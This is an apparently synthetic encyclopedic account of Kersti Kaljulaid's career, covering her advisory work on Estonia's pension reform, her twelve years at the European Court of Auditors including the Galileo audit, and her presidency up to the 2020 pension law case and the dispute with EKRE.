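# Kersti Kaljulaid: career and public offices

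## Education, business and advising the prime minister, 1987–2004

Kersti Kaljulaid (born 1969) was President of Estonia from 2016 to 2021, the first woman to hold the office, and led the Estonian Olympic Committee from 2024 to 2026. Before the presidency, she spent twelve years as Estonia's member of the European Court of Auditors, which audits the European Union's finances. Her CV, *Kersti Kaljulaid* (2026), also lists senior positions in energy, investment banking and telecommunications, all before 2004.

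Estonia regained its independence from the Soviet Union in August 1991. The new state freed prices and trade early, brought back its own currency, sold state-owned firms and adopted a low flat-rate income tax (Raudla 2004, *Analysis of Pension Reforms Establishing Multi-pillar Schemes*). The Riigikogu, a single-chamber parliament of 101 members, makes the laws, and the government, led by the prime minister, holds executive power. The president is head of state and signs acts of parliament into law, but directs no ministry and has little executive power. Kaljulaid's three years in the prime minister's office therefore put her closer to the daily work of government than the presidency later did.

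### Degrees and first jobs

Kaljulaid left secondary school in Tallinn in 1987. She had belonged to a students' scientific association there and specialised in ornithology, according to estonia.ee's *Kersti Kaljulaid becomes the first female president of Estonia*. In 1992 she graduated from the University of Tartu with a bachelor's degree in biology, specialising in genetics, according to the Court of Auditors' CV, *Kersti Kaljulaid*. Her own CV lists the subject as genetic engineering. The biographies list no laboratory post afterwards.

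Kaljulaid received her second Tartu degree, a Master of Business Administration, in 2001, while she was working for the prime minister. Her thesis was about improving the management of foundations set up by the state. Under Estonian law, a foundation has no members or shareholders. A management board runs it and a supervisory board oversees it, so the state has to steer the foundations it sets up largely through the people it appoints to their supervisory boards. Kaljulaid soon served on the supervisory board of a genome foundation.

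Her business career began at Eesti Telefon, the state-owned telephone company, where she was sales manager for telephone switchboards. She then worked as a project manager in the investment business of Hoiupank, a bank, before moving to Hansapank Markets, the investment banking department of another bank. The year she started in business is uncertain. The Council of Women World Leaders' *Kersti Kaljulaid* gives 1994, while the Catt Center's *Kersti Kaljulaid*, a profile from Iowa State University, gives 1996. The later date fits her posts at Eesti Telefon in 1996–97 and Hoiupank in 1997–98. The Court's CV doesn't resolve the difference because it lists her jobs only from 1998, beginning with Hansapank Markets.

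At Hansapank Markets she was an associate working on mergers, acquisitions and privatisations, responsible for due diligence and company valuation. In due diligence, the buyer's advisers check the target company's accounts, debts, contracts, property titles and pending lawsuits for anything that would lower the price or stop the purchase. Valuation uses these findings to estimate what the company is worth, usually by discounting its expected future cash earnings to today's value or by comparing it with similar companies sold recently. In a privatisation the state is the seller, so taxpayers lose money if the valuation is too low. Both valuation methods were probably difficult to apply in Estonia in 1998, when the market economy was only a few years old and companies had short financial records.

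### Economic adviser to Mart Laar, 1999–2002

In 1999 Kaljulaid became economic policy adviser to Prime Minister Mart Laar. A widely used biography published by the e-Governance Conference (2018) gives the dates as 1999 to 2002 in its main text, but its career list has her advising Laar from 1992. The Court's CV, a more reliable source, also gives 1999. The error may have arisen because Laar headed an earlier government from 1992 to 1994, but Kaljulaid had only just graduated when it took office.

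Much of the job was coordination. According to the Court's CV, she worked between the prime minister's office, the Bank of Estonia (the central bank), the finance ministry and the ministries that spent the most. She also handled relations with the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and three development lenders: the World Bank, the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development and the Nordic Investment Bank. As an adviser she had no vote in cabinet, so her influence would have depended on what she told Laar and on what she could get ministries to agree to before a question reached him.

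Each year she also helped Laar negotiate the budget with individual ministers. Money was tight. Estonian law did not allow the state budget to run a deficit, as the pensions magazine IPE noted in early 2002, so a minister who wanted more money had to find extra revenue or take it from another allocation. The economy had barely grown in 1999. Early that year, ahead of an election, politicians had raised pensions by more than 20 per cent, and pension spending reached 7.9 per cent of national output, according to Leppik's 2006 dissertation on how the pension system changed, *Eesti pensionisüsteemi transformatsioon*. By 2002 the share had fallen to 6.3 per cent.

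### The pension reform

The pension reform affected Estonian life more than anything else Kaljulaid worked on for Laar, but her role in it is also the easiest to overstate, because the plan predated her involvement. A government commission drew up the concept in 1997, and the Riigikogu passed the laws on the state pension and on voluntary saving in 1998. Two large parts remained for Laar's government: a compulsory scheme of invested savings, and a rule for raising state pensions every year.

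The finished system had three parts, which specialists call pillars. The first is the state pension, which works on a pay-as-you-go basis: today's contributions pay today's pensioners. Employers paid a social tax of 33 per cent on top of wages, of which 13 percentage points went to health insurance and 20 to pensions. Raudla sets out the formula for an individual's old-age pension, which comes to this:

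monthly pension = base amount + value of one year × (years of service before 1999 + annual factors since 1999)

An annual factor is the pension contribution paid for a person in a given year, divided by that year's average contribution. Someone on average pay earns a factor of 1, and someone on twice that earns 2. In 2003 the base amount was 37 euros, and each year of service before 1999 or factor of 1 after it added 2 euros. A person with 30 years of service before 1999 and four years on average pay after it would have received 37 + 2 × 34, or 105 euros a month. Before 1999 only the length of service counted. The new factors tied part of the pension to earnings again and gave workers a reason to want their full wage declared.

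Contributions to the second pillar, the compulsory funded part, were invested in the worker's own name. Workers paid in 2 per cent of gross salary, and the state added 4 per cent, diverted from the 20 per cent that would otherwise have gone to the state pension. The combined 6 per cent bought units in a private pension fund the worker chose. Joining was compulsory for people born in 1983 or later and optional for older workers, but nobody who joined could leave. At retirement the savings normally bought an annuity, a regular income for life. Funds could hold up to half their assets in shares, and savers bore the investment risk because the state did not guarantee the value of the units. A protection fund compensated savers only for losses caused by a manager breaking the rules, covering the first 10,000 euros in full and 90 per cent of the rest.

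The third pillar is voluntary saving with a tax incentive. Savers could choose an insurance policy or a pension fund and deduct contributions of up to 15 per cent of their income from their taxable income. From the age of 55 they could take the money as a lump sum taxed at 10 per cent, instead of the normal 26 per cent, or as a tax-free annuity.

Compulsion in the second pillar split the coalition. The first design covered everyone under 50 and the next everyone under 35, after which part of the government wanted no compulsion at all. Eiki Nestor, the social affairs minister, later described the bargaining to IPE. Nestor's party and Laar's Pro Patria Union accepted the extra 2 per cent, but the free-market Reform Party regarded it as a tax rise. Limiting compulsion to new entrants to the labour force was the way out, and on those terms, as Nestor put it, "they could eat the 2%". (IPE dates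 Nestor's ministry to 1994–95, which cannot be right: Siim Kallas, the finance minister in the story, held that post from 1999 to 2002, according to the World Economic Forum's *Siim Kallas*.)

The yearly increase in state pensions was even harder to settle. Nestor wanted to link it to social tax receipts, which rise with wages and employment, and Kallas wanted to link it to inflation. Nestor lost twice in cabinet before the two agreed to use the average of both measures. Nestor thought the government had to promise existing pensioners regular increases to justify to them the diversion of 4 points to younger people's accounts. But Nestor came to see the compromise as a mistake because politicians could still win votes with additional rises.

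According to the Court's CV, Kaljulaid took part in preparatory work for the reform in association with the ministers of finance and social affairs, who were on opposite sides of the indexation dispute. This is plausible work for a prime minister's adviser, and important when a coalition is quarrelling, but it does not make her the author of the scheme. Leppik gives the central role to the reform commission, which from 1999 brought together the same two ministers and experts from their ministries, and he regards the social affairs ministry as the key player. He sat on the commission from 1997 to 2001 and warns that his reconstruction is one version of events, but in IPE's interview with Nestor, ministers also settle the contested points.

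Her dealings with the international lenders also add little to her share in the reform. Some scholars credit the World Bank with a large influence on the Estonian reform, and the 1997 concept followed the Bank's general model. Leppik judges that the Bank and the IMF both played fairly small direct roles, and that the European Commission, which made the reform a priority for Estonia's accession to the EU, played a more direct one. Raudla cites earlier research that Estonia turned down the Bank's offer of direct resources to avoid depending on it, though officials used its projection model.

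Laar resigned in January 2002, and Kaljulaid's time as adviser ended that year. The funded part of the pension system opened for subscriptions in May under the next prime minister, Kallas. The working estimate was that 15 to 25 per cent of the workforce of 630,000 would join, at most about 157,000 people. By the end of October 207,200 had joined, and a year later 351,154. Leppik attributes the high take-up partly to low state pensions and partly to a good slogan, "You pay 2%, the state pays 4%", which drew attention away from the rise in total contributions. Estonia was the only country in Central and Eastern Europe to raise the overall contribution rate when it introduced such a scheme.

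High take-up is weak evidence that people chose well. Raudla argues that to decide sensibly, people had to guess investment returns, future interest rates and life expectancy, and that the launch campaign did not make clear that joining would reduce their state pension. The diverted 4 points also left less money for existing pensioners, and the opposition Centre Party campaigned on this with the slogan that Nestor had stolen the 4 points. According to the investors' federation Better Finance, the funded part became voluntary with automatic enrolment from 2021. Kaljulaid had opposed this change as president in 2020.

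### Iru, the genome board, radio and party politics

After working in the prime minister's office, Kaljulaid returned to a state-owned company in 2002 as finance manager of the Iru power plant. The plant produced heat and electricity near Tallinn and belonged to the national energy company, Eesti Energia. That September she became managing director. Several biographies combine the two jobs as "CFO and CEO, 2002–2004", which obscures how short the first one was, but the Court's CV lists them separately. According to the Catt Center, she was the first woman to run a power plant in Estonia. Managing director was also her first job leading an organisation, after years of valuing companies and advising on budgets.

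She had meanwhile represented the government on the supervisory board of the Estonian Genome Foundation, which collects DNA samples and health data from volunteers for research. The role suited her genetics degree and the thesis she was writing on how the state manages its foundations. It is unclear when she left the board. The e-Governance Conference biography lists her as a member from the foundation's creation until 2002, the Council of Women World Leaders biography gives 2001 to 2004, and the Court's CV gives no dates. As a government representative, she might well have stepped down when she left the prime minister's office, which would support the 2002 date, but that is only an inference.

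Kaljulaid also became a public commentator. From 2002 to 2004 she was one of the speakers on *Keskpäevatund* ("Midday Hour"), a weekly talk show about domestic and economic affairs on the private station Radio Kuku. She returned to the station as editor of *Eurominutid* ("Euro-minutes") from 2007 to 2016, so Estonian listeners could hear her during most of her time abroad.

Kaljulaid's only party membership was in the Pro Patria Union, Laar's conservative party, from 2001 to 2004. She never stood for election as its candidate. She joined when she had been advising Laar for about two years, and her membership ended in the year she left Iru for the European Court of Auditors in Luxembourg.

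## Member of the European Court of Auditors, 2004–2016

Kaljulaid became Estonia's first member of the European Court of Auditors in Luxembourg on 7 May 2004, six days after the country joined the European Union. The government of Juhan Parts had proposed her, although her party, the Pro Patria Union, was then in opposition. She served two six-year terms and stayed five months beyond the second because Estonia's governing parties could not agree on a successor.

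### What the Court does and who sits on it

The Court checks whether the EU has collected and spent its money lawfully and managed it soundly, as its then president explained in a speech (Lehne, 2018). Despite its name, it does not try cases. It can audit nearly every EU body, but at the European Central Bank it may examine only how efficiently the management operates.

Much of the work takes place in the member states, because national authorities pay out most of the EU's money. Vítor Caldeira, then the Court's president, put their share at more than 80 per cent in a speech printed in the European Court of Auditors' *Journal* (2009). Auditors follow a payment from the European Commission, the EU's executive, down to the farmer, university or road builder who receives it. The Court publishes its findings, and the European Parliament draws on them when it decides each year whether to approve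 the Commission's handling of the budget. The Court cannot fine anyone or order a repayment.

Every member state has one seat on the Court. Its government proposes a candidate, and the Council of the EU, where national ministers meet, appoints the member after consulting the Parliament. Under the treaty rules quoted in the Council of the European Union's *Partial renewal of the members of the Court of Auditors* (2015), members must come from an external audit body or be "especially qualified", and their independence must be beyond doubt. Kaljulaid had never worked for an audit body, so she presumably qualified through her experience of company valuation, budget negotiations and running a power plant.

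The Parliament's opinion does not bind the Council, and for years its hearings were a formality, until near the end of Kaljulaid's time at the Court. In March 2016 the Parliament's budgetary control committee voted against three of six candidates, which reportedly surprised them, according to *Making oversight work* (2016), a page by the Parliament's Greens/EFA political group.

Each member has a small private office, called a cabinet, and takes charge of particular audits. Career auditors do most of the testing and drafting, and the members then decide on the text together, as a college. The European Court of Auditors' *Annual Report on the Implementation of the Budget* (2009), which covers 2008, lists all 27 members at the front, including Kaljulaid. Her posts therefore show which work she oversaw, but the Court as a whole is responsible for the findings.

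### Kaljulaid's posts in Luxembourg

She began in Audit Group II, which covered structural policies (mainly aid to poorer regions), transport, research and energy. According to the Council of Women World Leaders' *Kersti Kaljulaid*, she worked on the financial audit of research funds from 2004 to 2006 and on structural policies from 2007 to 2010. By September 2009 the German member, Harald Noack, was in charge of research and transport, which is consistent with those dates.

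She also sat on the joint audit committee of Europol, the EU's police agency. Member states then financed Europol directly, outside the EU budget, so a separate three-member committee appointed by the Court audited its accounts. The Court's CV of Kaljulaid gives no dates for this post, but the later biographies date it to 2005–2007 and list her as chair in the last year.

From March 2006 to March 2008 she chaired the Court's Administrative Committee, which handled the running of the institution. In February 2008 she joined the group responsible for coordination, communication, evaluation, assurance and development (CEAD) to represent her audit group. CEAD wrote the audit manuals, coordinated the annual report and checked the quality of other teams' drafts. It also took part in a peer review of the Court, in which auditors from Austria, Canada, Norway and Portugal concluded in late 2008 that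 the Court worked independently and objectively.

In June 2010 the Court replaced its audit groups with chambers that could adopt special reports on their own, though the full Court still adopted the annual report. Kaljulaid moved to the CEAD chamber as the member responsible for the statement of assurance, the yearly opinion on the EU's accounts and payments. According to the Court's CV, she held that post until December 2013 and in January 2014 joined the chamber for natural resources, which audits farm spending.

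The later biographies from the Council of Women World Leaders and the e-Governance Conference differ from the Court's CV. Both list her as coordinating the annual report and statement of assurance from 2010 to 2016, and date her agricultural work to 2016 alone. But both also list her as responsible for the annual report's methodology and preparation from 2010 to 2014, which is hard to reconcile with the longer dates. The Court's CV gives months as well as years and comes from her employer, so its dates are safer to use.

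### How a statement of assurance is made

The statement contains two opinions. The first is on whether the accounts give reliable figures for income, spending, assets and debts. The second is on whether the EU was entitled to make the payments behind those figures. Most of the argument is about the second opinion, which the Court reaches by checking a sample of transactions.

Auditors first draw a sample of payments from the year's spending, about 1,200 a year by the end of Kaljulaid's time in the post. Larger payments are proportionally more likely to be selected, so a payment of 2 million euros is twice as likely to enter the sample as one of 1 million. Each payment drawn represents an equal share of total spending.

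The auditors next test each payment against the rules that govern it. They may measure a farmer's fields, compare a research project's claimed salaries with its payroll, or check whether a town held an open tender before it hired a builder. If a breach affects the amount due, they record the share of the payment that the EU should not have paid. The estimated error rate is the average of these shares across the sample, counting correct payments as zero.

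An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose a budget of 100 million euros and a sample of 50 payments, each standing for 2 million euros of spending. The auditors find 47 payments correct and three with errors:

- A farmer received 10 per cent too much because some of the land did not qualify.
- A university charged the EU for ineligible staff costs, making 20 per cent of its payment wrong.
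- A town awarded a road contract without the tender the law required, so the whole payment, 100 per cent, counts as an error.

error rate = (10 + 20 + 100 + 47 × 0) / 50 = 2.6 per cent

The estimate for the whole budget is therefore 2.6 million euros of irregular payments. The Court treats an error rate above 2 per cent as material, meaning large enough to matter to people who rely on the accounts, so this budget would fail. But if the sample had contained a correct payment instead of the road contract, the rate would have been 0.6 per cent and the budget would have passed. Because one payment can change the result this much, the Court uses a much larger sample and publishes a range around its best estimate.

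If the error rate is below 2 per cent, the Court normally gives the payments a clean opinion. If the rate is higher, it gives a qualified opinion when the problem is confined to part of the budget, and an adverse opinion when errors are widespread.

Each report appears in the November after the year it covers, so four came out while Kaljulaid held the post. The Court estimated the error rate in payments at 3.3 per cent for 2009, 3.7 per cent for 2010, 3.9 per cent for 2011 and 4.8 per cent for 2012. It accepted the accounts as reliable in all four years but never gave a clean opinion on the payments as a whole. Much of the testing for 2009 must have been complete before she took over in June 2010. The estimate for 2013, the last year she was responsible, was 4.7 per cent, and the Court published it after she had changed chambers.

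The error rate measures how well the Commission and national authorities applied the rules, so its rise between 2009 and 2012 does not reflect on her work. Part of the last increase also came from the Court's decision to exclude advances from its sample for 2012. Advances rarely contain errors, because the recipient has not yet claimed any costs, so excluding them raises the average.

An error is a payment that breaks a rule for any reason, including a misread map or a badly drafted form, so a rate of 4.8 per cent does not mean that fraudsters took 4.8 per cent of the budget. Fraud requires deliberate deception. When the Court's auditors suspect it, they inform the EU's anti-fraud office, OLAF, according to the reference article *European Court of Auditors*. The town in the example may have acquired a good road at a fair price, but without competing bids nobody can be sure. A payment can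 also follow every rule and buy something useless, which a statement of assurance would not reveal. The Court therefore also carries out performance audits to check whether a programme achieved its aims at a reasonable cost.

### The Galileo audit

The performance audit that biographers most often connect with Kaljulaid concerned Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system. The Court's Special Report 7/2009, *The Management of the Galileo Programme's Development and Validation Phase* (2009), covers September 2003 to December 2006, when a temporary body, the Galileo Joint Undertaking, managed the programme for its founders, the Commission and the European Space Agency (ESA). The report also follows events to the end of 2008.

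The auditors asked why a planned deal with private investors had collapsed, why the technology was late and over budget, and whether the research grants had been useful. They also examined how well the Joint Undertaking had combined Galileo with EGNOS, an existing European system that makes GPS signals more accurate, and whether the programme was properly led. They read files, interviewed officials, bidders and industry representatives, and surveyed 482 recipients of research grants.

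In 2002 the Council wanted private companies to pay at least two-thirds of the cost of deploying the Galileo satellites, in return for the right to run the system. Two groups of companies reached the final selection, but the Joint Undertaking could not choose between them and in June 2005 let them merge into a single bidder. Talks started in January 2006 and stalled a year later. The Court found the partnership badly prepared and unrealistic. Consultants had twice advised the public side to work out what Galileo would cost without private partners, so that it could judge whether the bids offered value, but nobody did.

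By the end of 2008 Galileo was five years late and had no operational satellites in orbit. Estimated costs had risen sharply:

| Estimate | Original, 2000 | Updated |
|---|---|---|
| Development and validation | €1.1 billion | €2.1 billion |
| All phases up to deployment | €3.33 billion | €5.58 billion |
| Public share of that total | €1.8 billion | €5.58 billion |

The public bill had therefore roughly tripled, because taxpayers now had to cover the private share as well as the overrun.

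The Court blamed several parties. The Joint Undertaking was supposed to supervise ESA's technical work, but ESA was also one of its founding members and helped govern it. Member states held up the negotiations and the technical work for the second half of 2005 while they argued over the make-up of the merged bidder and the location of control centres and headquarters. The Commission repeated the Joint Undertaking's optimistic progress reports and took no significant corrective action until March 2007, although the delays and overruns had become apparent in 2005. The Joint Undertaking missed most of its objectives, but the Court accepted that this was largely for reasons outside the Joint Undertaking's control.

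The report made five recommendations. The Commission, which had proposed itself as the new programme manager, should acquire the staff, legal powers and long-term funding the role required. It should decide what Galileo was for, including whether it had to break even. It should take enough time to prepare commercial operation. It should also establish what users needed, what they would pay and who would be liable if the service failed. Before creating any more joint undertakings, it should make sure each one had a compelling reason to exist and a structure that made it possible to manage.

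The Commission considered the assessment exaggeratedly negative, according to Agence Europe's *Court of Auditors is highly critical of initial Galileo management* (2009). It could hardly dispute the delay, which it had acknowledged in May 2007, or the updated costs, which came from its own documents and ESA's. It could still disagree about how much of the failure was its fault. It had already begun to act on some of the criticism by bringing over about 30 experts from the agency that had succeeded the Joint Undertaking.

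Kaljulaid's role in the Galileo audit is uncertain. Later biographies call her the auditor of the Galileo project from 2004 to 2007, but her name does not appear in the report's description of its methods or on its signature page. Caldeira signed the report on behalf of the Court, which adopted it on 14 May 2009. Better evidence is an interview in the Court's *Journal* with Els Brems, who led the audit team from January 2008. Brems said six people worked on the audit, two of them from "the Estonian Cabinet", presumably Kaljulaid's private office.

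The dates are also consistent with her involvement in the audit. A preliminary study ran from May 2005 to autumn 2006, the Court adopted the audit plan in April 2007, and the audit work took another 13 months. If the years in the biographies are correct, Kaljulaid oversaw the preparation and the early fieldwork, and the audit continued after her responsibility ended. Brems found the internal reporting phase hardest, because the team had to persuade managers, members and their cabinets to accept conclusions that might contradict established opinions.

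### Work in Estonia and a delayed departure

Kaljulaid remained a public figure in Estonia throughout these years. She edited her radio programme on European affairs and wrote opinion articles for the Estonian press about economic and social questions and Estonia's place in the EU. European Movement Estonia named her European of the Year in 2009, and in 2014 the Open Estonia Foundation gave her an award for explaining the EU to Estonian audiences.

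She also helped to govern the University of Tartu, where she had taken both her degrees. According to the Council of Women World Leaders, she sat on the university's advisory board from 2009 to 2011 and chaired its council from 2012 to 2016. The council is the university's highest decision-making body and approves its budget and development plan.

In November 2015, the Praxis Center for Policy Studies, an Estonian think tank, chose Kaljulaid as its next head. The Estonian government was due to propose her successor at the Court by 7 February 2016 but missed the deadline. Her second term expired on 6 May, but under the EU treaty, members of the Court stay in office until they are replaced, so she remained an auditor and could not start at Praxis.

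*Court of auditors member to be determined in coming weeks*, an article in the newspaper Postimees, explained the delay. In autumn 2015 the finance minister, Sven Sester, had proposed Juhan Parts, the former prime minister whose government had sent Kaljulaid to Luxembourg. Parts belonged to Sester's party, the Pro Patria and Res Publica Union, and the post would have given him a comfortable way to leave politics. The Social Democrats, another coalition party, objected. Neither side would give way, and there was little urgency because Kaljulaid was still doing the job.

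In September 2016 Kaljulaid took on another role in Tallinn, chairing a new advisory board at the Riigikogu that monitored long-term developments in Estonian society. Two weeks later, on 3 October, the Riigikogu elected her president, and she sent her resignation to the Council of the European Union the same day. Postimees had described Parts's chances as fading, but the government soon chose him. According to Postimees' *Opposition against Parts as ECA representative*, Prime Minister Taavi Rõivas called the decision unanimous. The Council appointed Parts on 19 December, more than seven months after Kaljulaid's term had expired.

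## President of Estonia, 2016–2021

No candidate won the presidency in five rounds of voting between 29 August and 24 September 2016, so the Riigikogu's party groups looked for someone outside the contest and chose Kaljulaid. She took the oath on 10 October 2016 and served one five-year term.

### How Estonia elects a president

Estonia elects its president indirectly. Under the Constitution (published in English by the state gazette, Riigi Teataja), the parliament, or Riigikogu, votes first, by secret ballot. A candidate must be nominated by at least 21 of the 101 members and needs 68 votes to win, which is two-thirds of the full membership regardless of attendance. If nobody reaches 68, members make new nominations and vote again the next day. If that also fails, a third round between the top two candidates follows the same day, also requiring 68 votes.

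If that fails too, the speaker has a month to convene the electoral college, which combines the members of the Riigikogu with representatives of local councils. The college holds at most two rounds, and a candidate needs only a majority of those taking part. The Constitution has no rule for what happens if the college doesn't elect a president, so Riigi Teataja's *President of the Republic Election Act* (2013) sent the election back to the Riigikogu, which had to vote within 14 days.

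*Presidendivalimised* (Toomla, 2016), a political scientist's account of how the rules came about, traces the two-thirds threshold to a single day's debate in February 1992. The assembly drafting the Constitution had just rejected direct election by 21 votes to 13. Liia Hänni, one of the drafters, wanted a president whom most parties could accept, and pointed to Hungary, where the first two rounds required two-thirds. Another member, Peet Kask, objected that a candidate with a bare majority would wait for an easier third round. The assembly therefore kept two-thirds in all three rounds and added the college to ensure that someone would be elected.

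In 2016 it did not. Deloy (2016), in *Kersti Kaljulaid elected President of the Republic of Estonia*, gives the votes:

| Date | Round | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 29 August | Riigikogu, first | Nestor 40, Reps 26, Jõks 24 |
| 30 August | Riigikogu, second | Kallas 45, Reps 32, Jõks 21 |
| 30 August | Riigikogu, third | Kallas 42, Reps 26, blank 30 |
| 24 September | College, first | Jõks 83, Kallas 81, Reps 79, Kaljurand 75, Helme 16 |
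| 24 September | College, second | Kallas 138, Jõks 134, blank 57, void 3 |

Two of the candidates, Eiki Nestor and Siim Kallas, had figured in the pension dispute of Laar's time. Nestor was now speaker of the Riigikogu, and Kallas was the Reform Party's candidate. Their parties had agreed that Nestor would stand in the first round and Kallas in the second. Mailis Reps stood for the Centre Party, and Mart Helme, the leader of EKRE, also ran. Allar Jõks, a former Chancellor of Justice, ran as an independent with the backing of two smaller parties. Marina Kaljurand had resigned as foreign minister to run.

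Blank ballots kept Kallas from winning the last round. Members who cast them count as taking part, so with 332 ballots cast he needed 167 votes, and he received 138. If the 57 members who cast blank ballots had stayed away, 138 would have been exactly enough. Toomla reads the 1996 debate on the election law as assuming that members who liked neither finalist would stay away. Paul Varul, the justice minister at the time, did foresee that the college might fail to elect a president, and told parliament that a new election would then have to follow.

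### The council of elders' candidate

The council of elders met for two days and announced Kaljulaid as its choice on 27 September. ERR News' *Council of Elders proposes Kersti Kaljulaid for president* reported that the other name under discussion was Jüri Luik, a diplomat who ran a defence think tank. In early summer Kaljulaid had turned down an offer to stand, according to Deloy. This time she accepted, and 90 members nominated her on 30 September.

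She was the only candidate on 3 October. The Riigikogu's *Kersti Kaljulaid was elected the President of the Republic* records that 81 of the 98 members taking part voted for her. The other 17 ballots were unmarked, though press reports usually call them abstentions. At least nine of her nominators therefore did not vote for her.

EKRE did not endorse her, although some accounts, including estonia.ee's, report endorsements from all six parliamentary parties. The party's first response was ambiguous. On 27 September the leader of its parliamentary group, Martin Helme, told ERR that his colleagues were not thrilled but that she could count on six or seven votes from them. According to The Baltic Times' *Estonia* (2016), after meeting her the next day he spoke of a wide gap in worldview and promised only that EKRE would not block the election. Hyndle-Hussein (2016), in *Kersti Kaljulaid nową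 prezydent Estonii*, attributes the party's refusal to her cosmopolitan outlook and her career in an EU institution. EKRE had only seven seats, so at least ten of the blank ballots must have come from other parties.

A more common complaint was that hardly anyone knew her. She had spent twelve years in Luxembourg and had taken no part in the campaign. DW's *Estonia elects first female president* (2016) described her as a surprise choice and not a household name. Kaljulaid partly agreed. Goble's *Like her predecessors, the new Estonian president understands the transforming power* summarises an open letter she wrote to the residents of Estonia before the vote, in which she said that a president chosen this way would start with meagre authority and might end up as "a porcelain statuette on the mantel".

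She responded by promising to travel the country and talk to people directly. She later moved her office for weeks at a time to Narva, south-eastern Estonia and Pärnu, and met most of the country's local councils, according to *President of the Republic of Estonia from 2016-2021*, a page on her own website. A poll from the first half of October 2016, cited in Baltic Worlds' *(Finally) breaking the deadlock* (2016), put her approval at 73 per cent, but two weeks is too short a time for people to have judged her work.

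### What a president can do

The president represents Estonia abroad, appoints its ambassadors, grants clemency and is supreme commander of national defence. The president also proposes candidates for Chief Justice, Auditor General and Chancellor of Justice. Most of these powers can be exercised only with another institution. For instance, the government proposes the ambassadors, and the Riigikogu votes on the Chief Justice.

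The president has more freedom in naming a prime minister. Within 14 days of a government's resignation, she nominates someone to form the next one, and the Riigikogu votes on the nominee. If the first attempt fails, she may nominate a second person, and after that the choice passes to the Riigikogu. She can decide who tries first, but she cannot stop a coalition with enough votes from taking office.

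Kaljulaid faced that limit in April 2019. She first nominated Kaja Kallas, Siim Kallas's daughter, whose Reform Party had won the parliamentary election, but the Riigikogu voted her down. Kaljulaid then nominated the sitting prime minister, Jüri Ratas of the Centre Party, who had a majority with EKRE and Isamaa, the successor to her old party.

Her other real power was over the promulgation of laws. The president can return a law to the Riigikogu within 14 days, with reasons. If the Riigikogu passes it again unchanged, the president must either sign it or ask the Supreme Court to declare it unconstitutional. If the Court finds the law constitutional, the president must sign it.

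### The pension law of 2020

Kaljulaid had helped to prepare the compulsory funded pension under Laar, and Ratas's second government wanted to make it voluntary. Savers could leave and withdraw their money before retirement, including the share the state had paid in. People already drawing a lifetime pension from an insurer could cancel the contract and take what remained.

The Supreme Court of Estonia's *Constitutional judgment 5-20-3* (2020) sets out the dates. The government introduced the bill on 14 November 2019. On 24 January 2020 it tied the bill to a vote of confidence, so the government would have to resign if the bill failed. The Riigikogu passed the bill on 29 January. On 7 February Kaljulaid refused to promulgate it. The Riigikogu passed it again without amendment on 11 March, and on 20 March she refused a second time and went to the Court.

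Her broadest argument concerned poverty in old age. The Constitution entitles people to state assistance when they are old, and Kaljulaid argued that this assistance had to provide a life considerably better than bare subsistence. She said that because the population was shrinking, each generation had to save part of its own pension or leave an unreasonable cost to the next. The average pension in 2018 was 41.9 per cent of the average wage, and according to the bill's explanatory memorandum, this ratio was expected to fall further with the reform than without it. The government replied that the constitutional duty covered only a minimum, which the state pension met. It added that the legislature should decide how to design the pension system, and that neither the president nor the courts should review such choices.

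The government found equality harder to answer. For example, the employers of two people who each earn 1,000 euros a month pay the same social tax. If one of them joined the funded scheme, 40 euros of that tax goes into her account every month, along with 20 euros from her salary. If the other never joined, the whole pension part of his tax goes to the state system. Under the new law, she could withdraw and spend the 40 euros a month, while he had nothing to withdraw. Kaljulaid called this a retroactive tax break. The government answered that the saver had paid the extra 20 euros, carried the investment risk and would receive a smaller state pension, so the two were never in the same position.

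If many savers left at once, funds would have to hold more cash and sell long-term investments early, and the savers who stayed would bear the cost. The government thought a run on the funds very unlikely. It pointed to a five-month notice period and an increase in the funds' borrowing limit from 10 to 25 per cent.

The Chancellor of Justice, Ülle Madise, the independent official who checks whether laws comply with the Constitution, agreed with Kaljulaid that the law was unconstitutional and proposed a milder version. Savers could have withdrawn their own 2 per cent contributions with the returns, while the state would have taken back its 4 per cent and converted it into state pension rights. This would have answered the complaint about equality and still let people leave. On the other side, Finance Minister Martin Helme of EKRE said around the time of the August hearing that political disputes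 belonged in parliament, according to ERR News' *Chief justice*.

All 19 justices heard the case, and on 20 October 2020 they dismissed Kaljulaid's application. According to the Supreme Court of Estonia's *The Supreme Court did not declare the pension reform unconstitutional* (2020), the Court accepted much of her account of the harm, finding that the law infringed property rights, equality and insurers' freedom to do business. But it held that people's greater freedom of choice outweighed these infringements, and that compensating people who had never joined would be very complicated and costly. It also agreed that the Constitution contains a separate right to assistance in old age, but said it could intervene only if that assistance clearly fell short or a law cut it arbitrarily, and the forecasts were too uncertain to show this.

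The Court ruled against Kaljulaid, but the justices considered her concerns serious and thought it right to test such a divisive law before it took effect. She signed the law on the day of the ruling. In a statement carried by ERR News' *President signs pension reform bill into law following court decision*, she said that one goes to the Court "not to win or lose, but to achieve legal clarity". Her challenge had delayed the law by almost nine months without changing its text. The decision may still matter to later cases, since Loom, an analyst at the Court, believes it changed the accepted understanding of the right to assistance in old age.

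### Speeches and the conflict with EKRE

Kaljulaid had written in her open letter that the Constitution does not mention the power of words, which a president always has. Her inaugural speech, *Presidential Inaugural Address* (Kaljulaid, 2016), was largely about how to use that power. She said a president could not create a fair society alone, but could keep long-term questions on the agenda and stand by people whom others might push aside.

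Kaljulaid considered civil society the most important factor in Estonia's security, because free people who trust one another will cooperate to defend their country. She cited the growing importance of the Defence League, a voluntary defence organisation. She believed Estonia should cherish its allies, but that responsibility for its sovereignty began with Estonia itself.

Kaljulaid was enthusiastic about the digital state. In *Kersti Kaljulaid*, an interview with the magazine Estonian World, she guessed that the average European spends four or five working days a year on official paperwork, which Estonians could usually avoid because so much of it was online. According to the OECD's short biography, *Kersti Kaljulaid, President of the Republic of Estonia*, she also favoured laws that leave room for business and government to digitalise.

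Free speech became a point of conflict when EKRE entered government. Kaljulaid had said at the start of her term that she would never be silent when Estonia's security or freedoms were at stake, or when someone treated weaker people unjustly. On 29 April 2019 she wore a sweatshirt reading "Sõna on vaba" ("Speech is free") to the swearing-in of Ratas's new government. She left her seat while Marti Kuusik, an EKRE minister facing allegations of domestic violence, took the oath.

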